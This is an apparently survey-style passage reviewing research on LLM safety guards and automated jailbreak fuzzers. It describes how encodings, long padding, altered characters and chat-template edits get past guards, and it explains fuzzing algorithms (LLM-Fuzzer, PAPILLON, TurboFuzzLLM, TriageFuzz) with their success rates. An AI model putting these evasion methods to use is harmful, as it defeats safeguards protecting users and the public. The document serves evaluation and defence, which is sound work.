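To bring the false-alarm rate back to 1%, the developer would have to cut the error rate per chunk to about 0.05%, which usually means raising the threshold and missing more attacks. Real errors are not independent, so the true rate would probably be lower than 18%, but a user who uploads whole books would still get more false alarms than one who asks short questions.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input filter that checks a single window before the main model answers, and scans longer inputs separately with a sliding window. This keeps the delay short for all users, but if the application doesn't wait for the second scan, the filter may flag an input after the model has already answered.

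### Guards with longer windows

The dilution that *LongGuard* measured can lower a guard's detection rate even when the whole prompt fits in its context window. The drop varied widely among the 15 guard configurations in that study. As prompts grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86% to almost zero and Llama Guard 4's from 56% to 7%. The rate for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, a reasoning guard from OpenAI, fell only from 84% to 69%.

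Splitting helps here for a different reason: it raises the share of harmful text in at least one chunk. *LongGuard* split inputs into chunks of 64 to 512 words, depending on the input's length. On many-shot jailbreaks, six guards caught an average of 74% without splitting and 100% with it. On the harmless-text attack by Shah and colleagues, the average rose from 65% to 81%.

These two test sets contain only attacks, so a guard that blocked everything would also score 100%. Splitting also helped on a test set that includes harmless text, where the average F1 score, which falls when a guard misses harmful inputs or raises false alarms, rose from 64.9 to 82.0. Averaged over five test sets, the gain from splitting was about 40 points for two of Nvidia's guards and zero for PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust. Another method, which needs less computation, makes certain attention heads concentrate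 more on the text they already weight most heavily. It gave an average gain of 12.6 points, compared with 21.8 for splitting.

### Tests on chat services

Fairoze and colleagues also tried their attack on 2025 versions of commercial chat services. They sent 12 harmful requests to each service and classified the answers by hand. Timed-release prompts worked for all 12 requests on Google Gemini, DeepSeek Chat and xAI's Grok, and for 11 on Mistral's Le Chat.

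The results for Gemini and DeepSeek are the strongest evidence of a filter bypass, because known jailbreaks without encoding always failed on them. Gemini responded to one with a generic error message, which looks more like a filter's response than a refusal by the model. On Grok and Le Chat, known jailbreaks already succeeded 92% of the time without encoding, though that figure includes answers with disclaimers and cases where the harmful content appeared only in the model's visible reasoning. Encoding mainly made those answers more complete.

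The team then looked for the length at which the attack begins to work on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Timed-release prompts became more likely to succeed than fail above about 800 tokens. Spaced-release prompts reached that point at about 10,000 tokens in the prompt or 12,500 in the response. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that these thresholds may correspond to the guard's limits.

The evidence for that is weak. The team started with 720 combinations of request and jailbreak, but kept only those where the ordinary jailbreak had failed and Gemini had decoded the text correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged its own answers. The prompts differed in content as well as length, and the longer jailbreaks may have been more persuasive. The team ran this experiment through the programming interface and notes that safety filters there are often weaker than on the chat website. The thresholds describe when this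 attack worked on this model and may not hold elsewhere.

ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted the attack. Fairoze and colleagues saw these services start to write harmful content and then remove it, and inferred that output filters were responsible. This is plausible because the main model has to write out the hidden request in plain text before acting on it, so an output filter could detect it. But they did not measure how often each service resisted, and an outside tester can't rule out that better safety training contributed.

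### Small changes to characters

An attacker can sometimes get past a guard without a cipher. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six guards on prompts with altered characters. The team came from Lancaster University and Mindgard, an AI security company. One guard was Azure Prompt Shield, Microsoft's commercial service, and the other five were models that anyone can download.

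They applied 12 kinds of change, such as accents, look-alike letters and invisible characters, to 78 jailbreaks and 476 prompt injections. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each guard classified as harmless, first unaltered and then averaged over the 12 changes. The figures for the unaltered attacks are 100% minus the published detection rates.

| Guard | Jailbreaks, original | Jailbreaks, altered | Injections, original | Injections, altered |
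|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 10.3 | 60.2 | 41.1 | 72.0 |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.2 | 70.4 |
| Nvidia NeMo Guard | 12.8 | 72.5 | – | – |
| ProtectAI v1 | 1.3 | 51.4 | 61.7 | 77.3 |
| ProtectAI v2 | – | – | 15.9 | 20.3 |
| Vijil | 0.0 | 91.7 | 0.9 | 88.0 |

ProtectAI v1 missed 77% of the altered injections, but it had already missed 62% of the same injections unaltered. Meta's guard caught nearly all of them unaltered but missed about 70% once they were altered. ProtectAI v2 was much harder to fool than v1, so a developer can make a small guard resistant to most of these changes.

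Averages understate what an attacker can do, since the attacker can choose the most effective technique. Hiding text in the invisible data attached to an emoji got every prompt past every guard. Deleting characters at random was the least effective technique, getting 8% of jailbreaks and 27% of injections through on average.

Hackett and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the guard classified the prompt as harmless, whether or not the main model then followed it. They checked that altered prompts still worked, but say this needs more rigorous measurement. A model that can't interpret the altered text won't follow it, so these figures are an upper limit on successful jailbreaks.

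The team also replaced or misspelled the words that most influenced a guard's decision, which was generally less effective. On average, this got 13% of jailbreaks past Azure Prompt Shield, only slightly more than the 10% it missed when the prompts were unaltered. When the team used an open guard to identify the influential words, the best result on Azure rose from 15.4% to 19.2%, or three more prompts out of 78.

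### Decoding and normalising before the check

Many of these tricks stop working if the application converts the text to a standard form, a step called normalisation, before the guard reads it. Normalisation can replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones, delete invisible characters and decode common encodings. It adds almost no delay, unlike a larger guard.

*Baszta* (2026) tested a safety classifier for Polish on six kinds of altered spelling, which changed 8.7% of its decisions. Normalisation cut this to 3.0% and completely undid the effect of look-alike letters. But the attacks and the code to reverse them came from the same study, and the paper warns that the result doesn't cover an attacker who adapts.

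In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested what happens when an attacker uses an encoding that the defender didn't plan for. Their guard checked outgoing data for a secret rather than filtering prompts, but unexpected encodings are a problem for both. The attack tricked GPT-4o into sending the secret in disguised form. A guard that looked for the exact secret let through 50% of the attempts. A guard that first reversed the encodings its designers had anticipated let none through, but all 20 attempts succeeded against it when they used a common cipher the designers had left out.

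Two other encodings that the guard didn't cover produced no leaks, but they also produced none without a guard, so the absence of leaks wasn't due to the guard. When Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o directly to encode the secret, it did so reliably in five of six encodings. A defender would therefore have to anticipate every encoding that the model can use.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, found that normalising new text helped detection but normalising the training data harmed it, because this removed the altered examples from which the detector could have learned. Developers of guard models could make the same mistake. Mindgard's *Bypassing LLM guardrails* (2025) recommends training guards on altered text and updating them as attacks change.

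### The cost in false alarms

Blocking every prompt that looks encoded, instead of decoding it first, would also block harmless prompts. Programmers paste encoded data when debugging, students practise ciphers, and people write one language in the script of another. Suppose one prompt in 200 contains harmless encoded text and one in 10,000 hides an attack in encoded text. Blocking all of them would turn away 50 harmless prompts for every attack. For this reason, *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a small filter that decodes Base64 before classifying a prompt, doesn't block on patterns alone.

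False alarms can also affect some users more than others. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested a scanner for shopping agents on 50 harmless texts. The false alarms were mainly on Hebrew policy documents, code blocks and step-by-step tutorials. The scanner handled look-alike letters and invisible characters on its own, but missed Base64 unless a separate step decoded it first.

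Training can reduce false positives. Almost half of the 1.26 million prompts in *HaloGuard*'s training data are harmless but written to resemble harmful ones, so that the guard learns to classify prompts by intent instead of vocabulary. A guard for encoded text would similarly need training on harmless encoded prompts.

### Larger guards and output filters

Running a large guard only on suspicious prompts would limit the average delay it adds. If 1% of prompts went to DeepSeek-R1, the average delay would rise by only about 35 milliseconds, although the users who sent those prompts would wait several seconds or more. Fairoze and colleagues object that the lightweight first stage would also have to decode a prompt to know that it was suspicious. They support this with results from YuFeng-XGuard, but they ran its fast and reasoning modes separately and never tested the decision to switch between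 them.

The objection is also too strong, because a first stage only has to detect that a prompt contains encoded text and can leave the decoding to the larger guard. Some small guards in the study seemed able to do this. An attacker could respond by making the encoded text look like ordinary prose. A first stage that uses the main model's activations, like the probe in Anthropic's newer system, avoids some of this difficulty because the main model has already decoded the text.

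Output filters share that advantage, but they act only after the main model has begun to produce the harmful content, and they have to cover everything the user can see. Fairoze and colleagues found cases in which DeepSeek, Le Chat and Grok refused a plain harmful request in the final answer but included the forbidden material in their visible reasoning. Length is a problem for output filters too. When *LongGuard* tested six guards on two sets of long answers, their average F1 scores were 52 and 54, and splitting the answers into chunks raised these to 78 and 76.

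## How a fuzzer for language models works

Researchers wrote many of the jailbreaks in the earlier experiments by hand. A fuzzer automates much of this work. LLM-Fuzzer is a useful example because its developers published the algorithm, the code and tests of the separate parts. Yu, Lin and colleagues described the first version in *GPTFUZZER* (2023) and presented a revised version under the new name at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024.

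### The loop

LLM-Fuzzer alters templates instead of complete prompts. A template is a passage of text, such as a fictional scenario, with a gap where the tester can insert any question. The fuzzer works as follows:

1. The tester fills a pool with seeds, which are templates that people have written.
2. The fuzzer selects a template from the pool.
3. It picks one of five mutation operators at random and has a helper model apply it, which produces a new template.
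4. It inserts a test question into the gap and sends the resulting prompt to the target model.
5. A judge classifies the answer as harmful or not.
6. If the answer is harmful, the fuzzer adds the new template to the pool. Otherwise it discards the template.
7. The fuzzer returns to step 2, and stops when it reaches its goal or runs out of queries.

Yu and colleagues started with 77 templates that people had shared online. They left out templates that worked only with one particular question. They rewrote multi-turn conversations as single messages so that each test would take one query.

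### Choosing a seed

Some templates work much better than others, so a fuzzer that treats them all equally wastes queries. But if it always picks the template with the best record, it may never discover that another is better. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule is a standard way to balance these two risks. It gives each seed a score and picks the highest:

score = *r̄* + *c* √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

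Here *r̄* is the seed's average reward, *n* is how many times the fuzzer has chosen it, and *N* is the total number of choices so far. With one question per template, the reward is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the fuzzer chooses the seed more often, and the constant *c* scales it.

The table shows three invented seeds after 100 choices, with *c* = 0.5.

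| Seed | Times chosen | Harmful answers | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 28 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| B | 30 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

The fuzzer chooses C, which has no record but a large bonus. If C keeps failing, its bonus shrinks, and after six failures its score is 0.577. By then A's score is 0.581, so the fuzzer goes back to A. If C succeeds on its first try, its score rises to 2.07 and the fuzzer keeps using it. The fuzzer may still choose B later, because B's bonus grows slowly while the fuzzer is choosing other seeds.

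### The tree search

Yu and colleagues found that UCB could concentrate on the descendants of a few early successes. Their alternative, MCTS-Explore, is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method for deciding which branches of a tree to explore. The original seeds branch from a common root, and each successful new template branches from the one it came from. The fuzzer starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest score. In the 2024 version, the score is

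score = *R*/*v* + √(2 ln *V* / *v*)

where *R* is the total reward a template has earned, *v* is the number of times the search has passed through it, and *V* is the same count for its parent. This is nearly the same as the UCB formula.

Standard tree search continues until it reaches a template with no descendants, so it never returns to a good template that already has some. MCTS-Explore therefore has a 10% chance of stopping after each move and mutating the template it has reached. It also reduces the reward for long paths:

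adjusted reward = max(reward − 0.1 × *L*, 0.2)

*L* is the number of points on the path, including the root. A success from an original seed has a path of two points and earns 0.8, while a path of six points earns 0.4. Every success earns at least 0.2, and a failure earns nothing. The fuzzer then credits the result to every template on the path.

Yu and colleagues compared five selection rules on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They tried each new template on the same 100 questions, so their limit of 50,000 queries allowed 500 templates. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered with the best single template, and the percentage it answered with at least one of the best five.

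| Selection rule | Best template | Best five |
|---|---|---|
| Each seed in turn | 29.2 | 56.6 |
| Random | 34.3 | 55.5 |
| Standard tree search | 50.2 | 78.4 |
| UCB | 53.8 | 81.7 |
| MCTS-Explore | 57.8 | 85.0 |

Using feedback to choose seeds clearly helped. The advantage of MCTS-Explore over plain UCB is less certain, because its lead was about four points and the standard deviation across its own runs was about three.

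### Mutation

LLM-Fuzzer has GPT-3.5 rewrite the templates so that they still make sense. There are five operators:

- *generate* writes a new template in a similar style but with different content;
- *crossover* combines two templates;
- *expand* adds text at the beginning;
- *shorten* condenses a template;
- *rephrase* rewords each sentence but keeps its meaning.

The helper model samples its output, so the same seed and operator can give a different result each time. *Expand* adds text only at the beginning because models often failed to follow instructions to insert it elsewhere. *Shorten* keeps prompts within the target's input limit.

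In the 2023 tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using all five operators produced a template that worked on 60% of the questions. *Crossover* alone reached 47% and *shorten* alone 23%. In the 2024 tests, removing any one operator lowered the best template's success rate by two to six percentage points, and removing *expand* lowered it the most. The smaller drops could be due to chance, and no single operator was essential.

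All five operators start from existing templates, which limits what the fuzzer can discover. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that its templates are often similar and that it has difficulty finding new kinds of attack. A later fuzzer, *PAPILLON* (2024), starts with an empty pool and bases its mutations on the question.

### Building the judge

A fuzzer needs a fast judge because it has to classify thousands of answers. To train theirs, Yu and colleagues combined the 77 templates with 100 questions and collected 7,700 answers from ChatGPT. Four researchers labelled them by hand in about three days, discussing and voting on the difficult ones. They counted an answer as a jailbreak if it contained the forbidden content, even if it also included a warning. They labelled an answer as a refusal if it adopted the role in the template but withheld the content.

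They used 80% of the answers to fine-tune RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, and kept the other 20% for testing. No question appeared in both sets. The table compares the fine-tuned model with four other judges on the 1,540 test answers.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Jailbreaks caught (%) | False alarms (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 71.0 | 34.3 | 8.8 | under 1 s |
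| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.6 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 4 min 21 s |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 12.3 | 9 min 15 s |
| GPT-4 | 92.0 | 92.5 | 8.2 | 1 h 27 min |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 96.2 | 94.1 | 2.7 | 37 s |

These figures imply that about 35% of the test answers were jailbreaks, so a judge that called every answer harmless would have been right about 65% of the time. The first two judges did barely better. Phrase matching also did badly in *JailbreakBench* (2024), agreeing with expert labels only 56% of the time.

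The RoBERTa judge did much worse on answers unlike those in its training data. *HarmBench* (2024) tested it on three sets of answers chosen to be hard to classify. Its accuracy was 96.3% on harmless answers from an unrelated dataset, 68.9% on answers that began with a refusal but then complied, and 35.2% on harmful answers to the wrong question. The last score was probably so low because the judge classified the answer without comparing it with the question. A fuzzer with this judge could therefore reward a template that makes the model write something harmful but unrelated to the request.

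*HarmBench* also advises against using the same judge to guide a search and to score its results, because the search can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. LLM-Fuzzer uses its RoBERTa judge for both. Scoring the results with an independent judge, or checking the successful answers by hand, would give a more reliable success rate.

### Feedback without code coverage

Code coverage lets AFL build on partial progress, but LLM-Fuzzer gives a template that nearly worked the same score of zero as one that had no effect, and discards both.

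Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuronFuzz* that this is a particular problem with well-defended models, which refuse almost every prompt. Sending more queries doesn't solve the problem, because the fuzzer learns very little from each refusal. The target also has to write an answer to every prompt before the judge can score it, which takes far more computation than reading the prompt.

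Testing each template on many questions gives more detailed feedback. If 18 of 20 answers are harmful, the reward is 0.9. But the minimum reward in MCTS-Explore removes some of this detail. Under the published formula, a new template made from an original seed gets a reward of 0.2 whether it works on 1 of 100 questions or 40.

Coverage also encourages variety. Without it, LLM-Fuzzer can fill its pool with close copies of one successful template. MCTS-Explore only partly corrects this by spreading the search across more branches. A fuzzer without coverage also can't measure how much it has left untested. If it finds nothing in 50,000 queries, the model may be robust, or the fuzzer may have tried too many similar prompts.

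Yu and colleagues list a coverage-guided version as future work. One candidate measure is neuron coverage, which is how many of a network's internal units a set of inputs activates, or how strongly. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports significant differences in coverage between ordinary prompts and jailbreaks, and proposes using those differences to generate test cases. But a fuzzer also needs a measure of which of two failed jailbreaks came closer to working, and a difference between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts doesn't provide one.

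Xu and colleagues use a more specific signal, the activity of neurons that reliably respond differently to harmful and harmless questions. They find these neurons by putting both kinds of question into the same templates. A simple classifier turns this activity into an alarm score between 0 and 1, and the fuzzer looks for templates that lower it. The score is available before the model starts to answer, so the fuzzer can rank prompts that would all end in refusal.

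This method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it directly on most commercial systems. A fuzzer that looks only for low alarm scores could also miss some jailbreaks. The alarm measures whether the model recognises a request as harmful, but some research on low-resource languages suggests that a model can recognise the harm and still fail to refuse.

### Results on models from 2023 and early 2024

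For the 2023 version, Yu and colleagues first tried the 77 human-written templates unchanged. These got Vicuna-7B, an open model, and ChatGPT to answer all 100 test questions, but Llama-2-7B-Chat answered only 54. They then ran the fuzzer on Llama with the other 46 questions, allowing up to 500 queries for each.

| Starting seeds | Questions answered, of 46 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 templates | 43 | 178 |
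| Only those that had worked on some question | 45 | 106 |
| The five most successful | 46 | 22 |
| Only those that had never worked | 21 | 359 |

Starting with only the good seeds made the search about eight times as fast as starting with all 77. But even templates that had failed on every question produced variants that worked, which suggests Llama had learned to resist particular wordings better than it resisted the tactics behind them.

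The 2024 tests used 100 questions that neither target would answer with any of the original templates. The targets were Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in July 2023, and a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024. With the same limit of 500 queries, the fuzzer succeeded on an average of 97 questions for GPT-3.5 and 90 for Llama. It used about 225 queries per question for GPT-3.5, costing roughly five US cents, and 345 for Llama, costing roughly six.

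These single-question tests provide little evidence about the full loop, because the fuzzer stopped at the first success and adds templates to its pool only after a success. Unless it carried the pool over between questions, each successful template was one mutation away from a human-written seed. With no rewards to compare, the selection rule would also have effectively tried the least-used seeds first. The 225 queries for GPT-3.5 equal about three tries for each of the 77 seeds.

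Stopping at the first success also makes false alarms matter more. The judge wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless answers in its own test. At that rate, most runs would have ended in a false success long before 225 queries, so the judge must have made fewer such errors here, perhaps because most answers were plain refusals. But even one false alarm per 1,000 harmless answers would give a 225-query run about a 20% chance of a false success.

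The tests with 50,000 queries did use the full loop, returning successful templates to the pool. The best template for GPT-3.5 worked on 89% of the 100 questions, and at least one of the best five templates worked on each of 93% of the questions. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the fuzzer used the same questions to find and rank the templates.

Yu and colleagues tested whether templates transferred to new questions and models. They developed templates on GPT-3.5, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together, with a budget of 150,000 queries, and rewarded a template only if it worked on all three. They then tried the best five on another 100 questions and 12 other models. On several models, including Llama-2-70B, Claude 1.2 and Google's PaLM 2, at least one of the five worked for more than 80% of the questions. The best single template worked for more than 40% of the questions on eight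 models. Gemini 1.0, then one of the newest models, was the most resistant.

The transfer results matter most for security because they mean an attacker could develop templates on a model with no query limits, then use only a few queries on the real target. But developers have since replaced the tested models, and the low rate on Gemini suggests that transfer was already becoming harder.

### FuzzLLM

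*FuzzLLM* (2023) appeared in the same month as the first version of LLM-Fuzzer but works differently. It divides a jailbreak into a template, a constraint such as a required style of answer, and a question. It has templates for three types of attack: role-play, limits on the form of the answer, and claims of special permission. Using these types alone or in combination gives 2³ − 1 = 7 classes. ChatGPT rewords the templates for variety, and the fuzzer fills them in with different constraints and questions.

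The tool generates the prompts in advance, without feedback from the target, and sends it a random sample of 300 from each class, or 2,100 in total. The table gives the percentage that succeeded on three 2023 models.

| Class | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 70.0 | 16.7 | 5.5 |
| Limits on the answer | 53.0 | 17.3 | 6.4 |
| Special permission | 63.7 | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| Role-play and limits on the answer | 80.0 | 50.0 | 38.3 |
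| All three | 89.7 | 26.3 | 17.7 |
| All seven classes | 75.3 | 23.6 | 13.5 |

On GPT-4, combining role-play with limits on the answer worked far better than using either alone, but adding claims of special permission roughly halved the success rate. A tester who tried each type separately would have badly underestimated how vulnerable GPT-4 was. The lowest success rates are uncertain because the model that labelled the answers was wrong about 4% of the time in a check on Vicuna's answers, which is as high as GPT-4's success rate for claims of special permission alone.

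When *FuzzLLM* limited Vicuna's answers to 64 tokens, the measured success rate rose from about 75% to 82%. Vicuna tended to repeat the harmful question before answering, so some of the shortened answers contained only the question, and the labelling model wrongly marked them as violations.

The success rates of the two fuzzers are not comparable. *FuzzLLM* reports the share of all its prompts that worked, while *LLM-Fuzzer* reports how many questions it could get answered with repeated attempts or its best templates. *FuzzLLM* is better for comparing known types of attack because it samples each one equally, while *LLM-Fuzzer* is better for finding a prompt that works because it directs more of its attempts to templates that are already succeeding.

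### Adding length and disguise

LLM-Fuzzer could already make some of the changes that weakened refusal in the earlier experiments, but it altered only the template and left the question in plain language. Yu and colleagues note that a filter could therefore catch the prompt by matching keywords.

| Change | Did LLM-Fuzzer have it? |
|---|---|
| Extra context before the question | Yes, through *expand* |
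| A new fictional or professional framing | Yes, through *generate* and *crossover* |
| Different wording of the template | Yes, through *rephrase* and *shorten* |
| Thousands of tokens of padding or invented dialogues | No |
| Altered characters | No |
| Ciphers and other encodings | No |
| Translation into other languages | No |
| Splitting up the question | No; Yu and colleagues left out an example that did this |

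A fuzzer could treat each missing change as another operator, and some later tools have added operators of this kind. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, describe earlier methods that swap characters or replace words with synonyms, and criticise them for doing so at random across the whole prompt. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) alters the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's message from the model's answer. Ordinary users of a commercial service normally can't change this formatting.

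Longer prompts make the search use many more tokens. LLM-Fuzzer used about 64,000 tokens to find a successful template for one GPT-3.5 question. Adding 10,000 tokens of padding to each of 225 prompts would bring the total to more than 2.3 million, about 36 times as many.

Keeping only successful templates also works badly when a fuzzer varies the length of its prompts. In tests by Kim and colleagues, prompts with two or 512 harmful dialogues often jailbroke Llama-3.1-70B, but prompts with 16 never did. A fuzzer that lengthened its prompts gradually would discard the versions with 16 dialogues and might never reach 512. Testers can avoid this by trying several very different lengths from the start, whatever the results at the shorter ones.

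Encodings are easier to generate than paraphrases because ordinary code can apply them and then reverse them to confirm that the meaning is preserved, but the target's answers are harder to judge. The target may answer in the same encoding, so the fuzzer has to decode the answer before classifying it. The target may also misread the question and write something harmful but irrelevant, which LLM-Fuzzer's judge usually misclassified in the *HarmBench* test. If the target can't decode the question at all, the fuzzer records a zero, as it does for a refusal.

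## Success rates reported by the developers of fuzzers

Developers of newer fuzzers report jailbreaking well-known models on 80% or more of their test questions, sometimes with no more than 25 queries per question. Many of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and most of the rates are the share of questions for which at least one of many attempts worked. Competing teams that reran some of the tools got very different results.

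### Starting without human-written templates

LLM-Fuzzer's human-written templates become less effective as developers train models against them. *PAPILLON* (2024) instead starts with an empty pool and has GPT-3.5 write a template for each question. In the first phase, it tries each question up to ten times, using role-play or a fictional setting built around the question, and adds the templates that work to the pool. In the second phase, it returns to the unanswered questions and can also adapt a successful template by adding three sentences about the new question. The two phases together use at most 100 queries per question.

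The fuzzer also keeps its prompts short and fluent to save money and to get past perplexity filters. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and strings of random characters score very high. The prompts written for GPT-3.5 had an average perplexity of 34.6, below the filter's threshold of 58.8.

*PAPILLON* reports success rates of 90% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 80% on GPT-4 and 58% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For Gemini Pro, it gives 82% in the main results but 74% in the abstract. Reusing successful templates seems to matter a lot. On GPT-4, role-play alone reached 34%, role-play with fictional settings reached 46%, and adding the operator that adapts earlier successes raised the rate to 80%.

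All the published rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests a test set of 50 questions. With a set that small, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate between about 67% and 89%.

### Spending fewer queries on bad templates

Testing a useless template on every question wastes queries. *TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025), developed at Amazon Web Services, is a faster version of LLM-Fuzzer that drops a template once its failures in a row reach 10% of the number of questions. With 200 questions, the limit is 20 failures, which saves up to 180 queries per template.

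TurboFuzzLLM also has five new mutation operators. Two add fixed instructions that discourage refusal, an idea Wei and colleagues had tested in 2023. Another uses a helper model to change a template in the same way the fuzzer changed an earlier template into a successful one.

To choose an operator, the fuzzer keeps a score, *Q*, for how well each one has worked on templates descended from the same original. After each test it updates the score:

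new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α*(*r* + *γM*)

Here *r* is the new template's success rate, *M* is the highest score of any operator for that original template, *α* sets how quickly the score changes, and *γ* sets how much weight *M* gets. Goel and colleagues used *α* = 0.4 and *γ* = 0.1. With these values, an operator's score rises from 0.2 to 0.332 if its new template works on half the questions and *M* is 0.3. The fuzzer chooses operators with high scores more often, but makes at least 20% of its choices at random so that it keeps trying the others.

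With a budget of 4,000 queries for 200 HarmBench questions, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 98% for GPT-4o and on all of them for five other models. In a second set of tests with the same budget, its success rates on five models ranged from 80%, for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, to 100%. It needed about 8,000 queries to reach 100% on that version.

Most of the improvement came from abandoning bad templates early. Without that rule, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 98% to 31%. Removing the new operators instead lowered it to 54%, and removing the new methods of choosing templates and operators lowered it to 76%.

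### Learning from refusals

NeuronFuzz needs access to the target's weights to rank refused prompts. TriageFuzz, which Chen and colleagues at Shandong University published in March 2026, is instead guided by a substitute model that the tester can inspect, in this case Llama-3.1-8B.

The method relies on different models tending to refuse the same prompts. The team trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to score how likely the model was to refuse a prompt. For most pairs of models, these scores ranked prompts in a similar order, often with a correlation of nearly 0.90.

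TriageFuzz then works as follows:

1. It uses an attention head in the substitute model to estimate which words contribute most to refusal.
2. A helper model groups those words into one to three phrases and rewrites them, leaving most of the prompt unchanged.
3. The fuzzer sends the new versions to the target and stops if one succeeds.
4. If they all fail, the substitute model scores them, and the fuzzer makes more variants of those with the lowest refusal scores.

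The share of new variants that prompt *i* receives is

*w*ᵢ = exp(−*s*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(−*s*ⱼ/*τ*)

where *s*ᵢ is its refusal score and *τ* controls how strongly the fuzzer favours low scores. Suppose three failed prompts score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and *τ* is 0.2. Their shares are about 2%, 12% and 87%, so out of ten new variants the first prompt gets none, the second gets one and the third gets nine.

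Chen and colleagues report success rates of 94% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 84% on GPT-4o and 80.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 25 queries per question. With ten queries, the rates were 68%, 50% and 47.5%. The best competing method they ran on Claude reached 28% with 25 queries. In that method, one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the target's answers.

Using a Qwen or Mistral model instead of Llama as the substitute model typically changed the success rate by only two to four percentage points. An attacker would therefore not need a model closely related to the target, although all the models in these tests may have similar training data.

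### Changing the format around the question

TemplateFuzz, which Shen and colleagues published in April 2026, alters the chat template around a question but not the question itself. It can change the system prompt, the earlier messages, the speaker labels, the markers between messages, and the start of the answer.

A badly damaged template can make a model produce nonsense, so the team tested each new template on ordinary multiple-choice questions as well as harmful ones. With the default template, eleven of the twelve open models answered fewer than 3% of the 520 harmful questions. The best new template for each model worked on an average of 90.5% of them, and at least one of the best five worked on 98.2%. Accuracy on the ordinary questions fell by about 1.1%, compared with more than 9.5% for an earlier attack that deletes or replaces the whole template.

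These results show that refusal in open models depends heavily on formatting. They are weaker evidence of a new danger, because anyone who can edit an open model's chat template usually also has its weights and could retrain it to stop refusing.

Users of commercial services can't edit the chat template, so Shen and colleagues imitated the altered formatting inside an ordinary prompt. They report success rates of 80% to 100% on GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner, averaging 90%. The attack is a jailbreak because the user writes the prompt, though they call it prompt injection.

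### The tests side by side

The table shows the main tests. AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests, and MD-Judge is a classifier trained to detect answers that break safety policies.

| Fuzzer | Targets and release dates | Questions | Query budget | Judge | A question counts if | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PAPILLON* | GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024); GPT-4 (June 2023); Gemini Pro (December 2023) | Part of AdvBench | 100 per question | RoBERTa and GPT-3.5 during the search, GPT-4 for the results | Any attempt works | 90; 80; 82 |
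| TurboFuzzLLM | GPT-4o (May 2024); GPT-4 (June 2023) | 200 from HarmBench | 4,000 in total | HarmBench's Llama 2 13B classifier | Any attempt works | 98; 80 |
| TriageFuzz | GPT-4o (May 2024); Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | HarmBench | 25 per question | MD-Judge | Any attempt works | 84; 80.5 |
| TemplateFuzz | Twelve open models (July 2023 to April 2025) | 520 from AdvBench | 100 rounds of 520 questions | Keyword rules | Any of the best five templates works | 98.2 on average |

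The budgets are not directly comparable. TurboFuzzLLM's 4,000 queries average 20 per question, but the fuzzer stops testing a question once it has an answer, so hard questions can get many more. TemplateFuzz's 100 rounds amount to 52,000 harmful queries per model, plus its ordinary questions.

Developers also calculate average query counts differently. *PAPILLON* reports an average of 27.2 queries on GPT-4 but leaves out the questions the fuzzer failed to get answered. If there were 50 questions, the fuzzer used 1,088 queries on the 40 successes and 1,000 on the ten failures, or about 52 queries per success. Goel and colleagues also count the queries used on failures, so only the higher figure is comparable with theirs.

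The success rate for the same set of templates can also vary widely depending on how many of them a tester counts. Goel and colleagues tried the templates they had found for GPT-4o on 100 new questions, without further mutation. The best template worked on 69% of the questions, at least one of the best five worked on 92%, and at least one in the whole set worked on 97%. The 69% figure is closest to the risk from a user who copies one popular prompt, while the 97% figure applies to an attacker willing to try every template.

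### How repeated attempts raise the rate

If each of *n* independent attempts has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2% chance per attempt, that is about 87% over 100 attempts. A model that refuses 98% of prompts could therefore appear highly vulnerable in a test that allows 100 attempts per question.

The formula also assumes the same chance of success for every question, but some questions are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 4% chance of success on half the questions and no chance on the other half. The average is still 2%, but 100 attempts per question will succeed on only about 49% of the questions, which is nearly all of the easier half.

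Variants of one prompt tend to fail together, which makes extra attempts less useful. Extra attempts are more useful to a fuzzer that learns from its results, because its later attempts should be better than its earlier ones. A commercial provider may also slow down or suspend an account after repeated failures.

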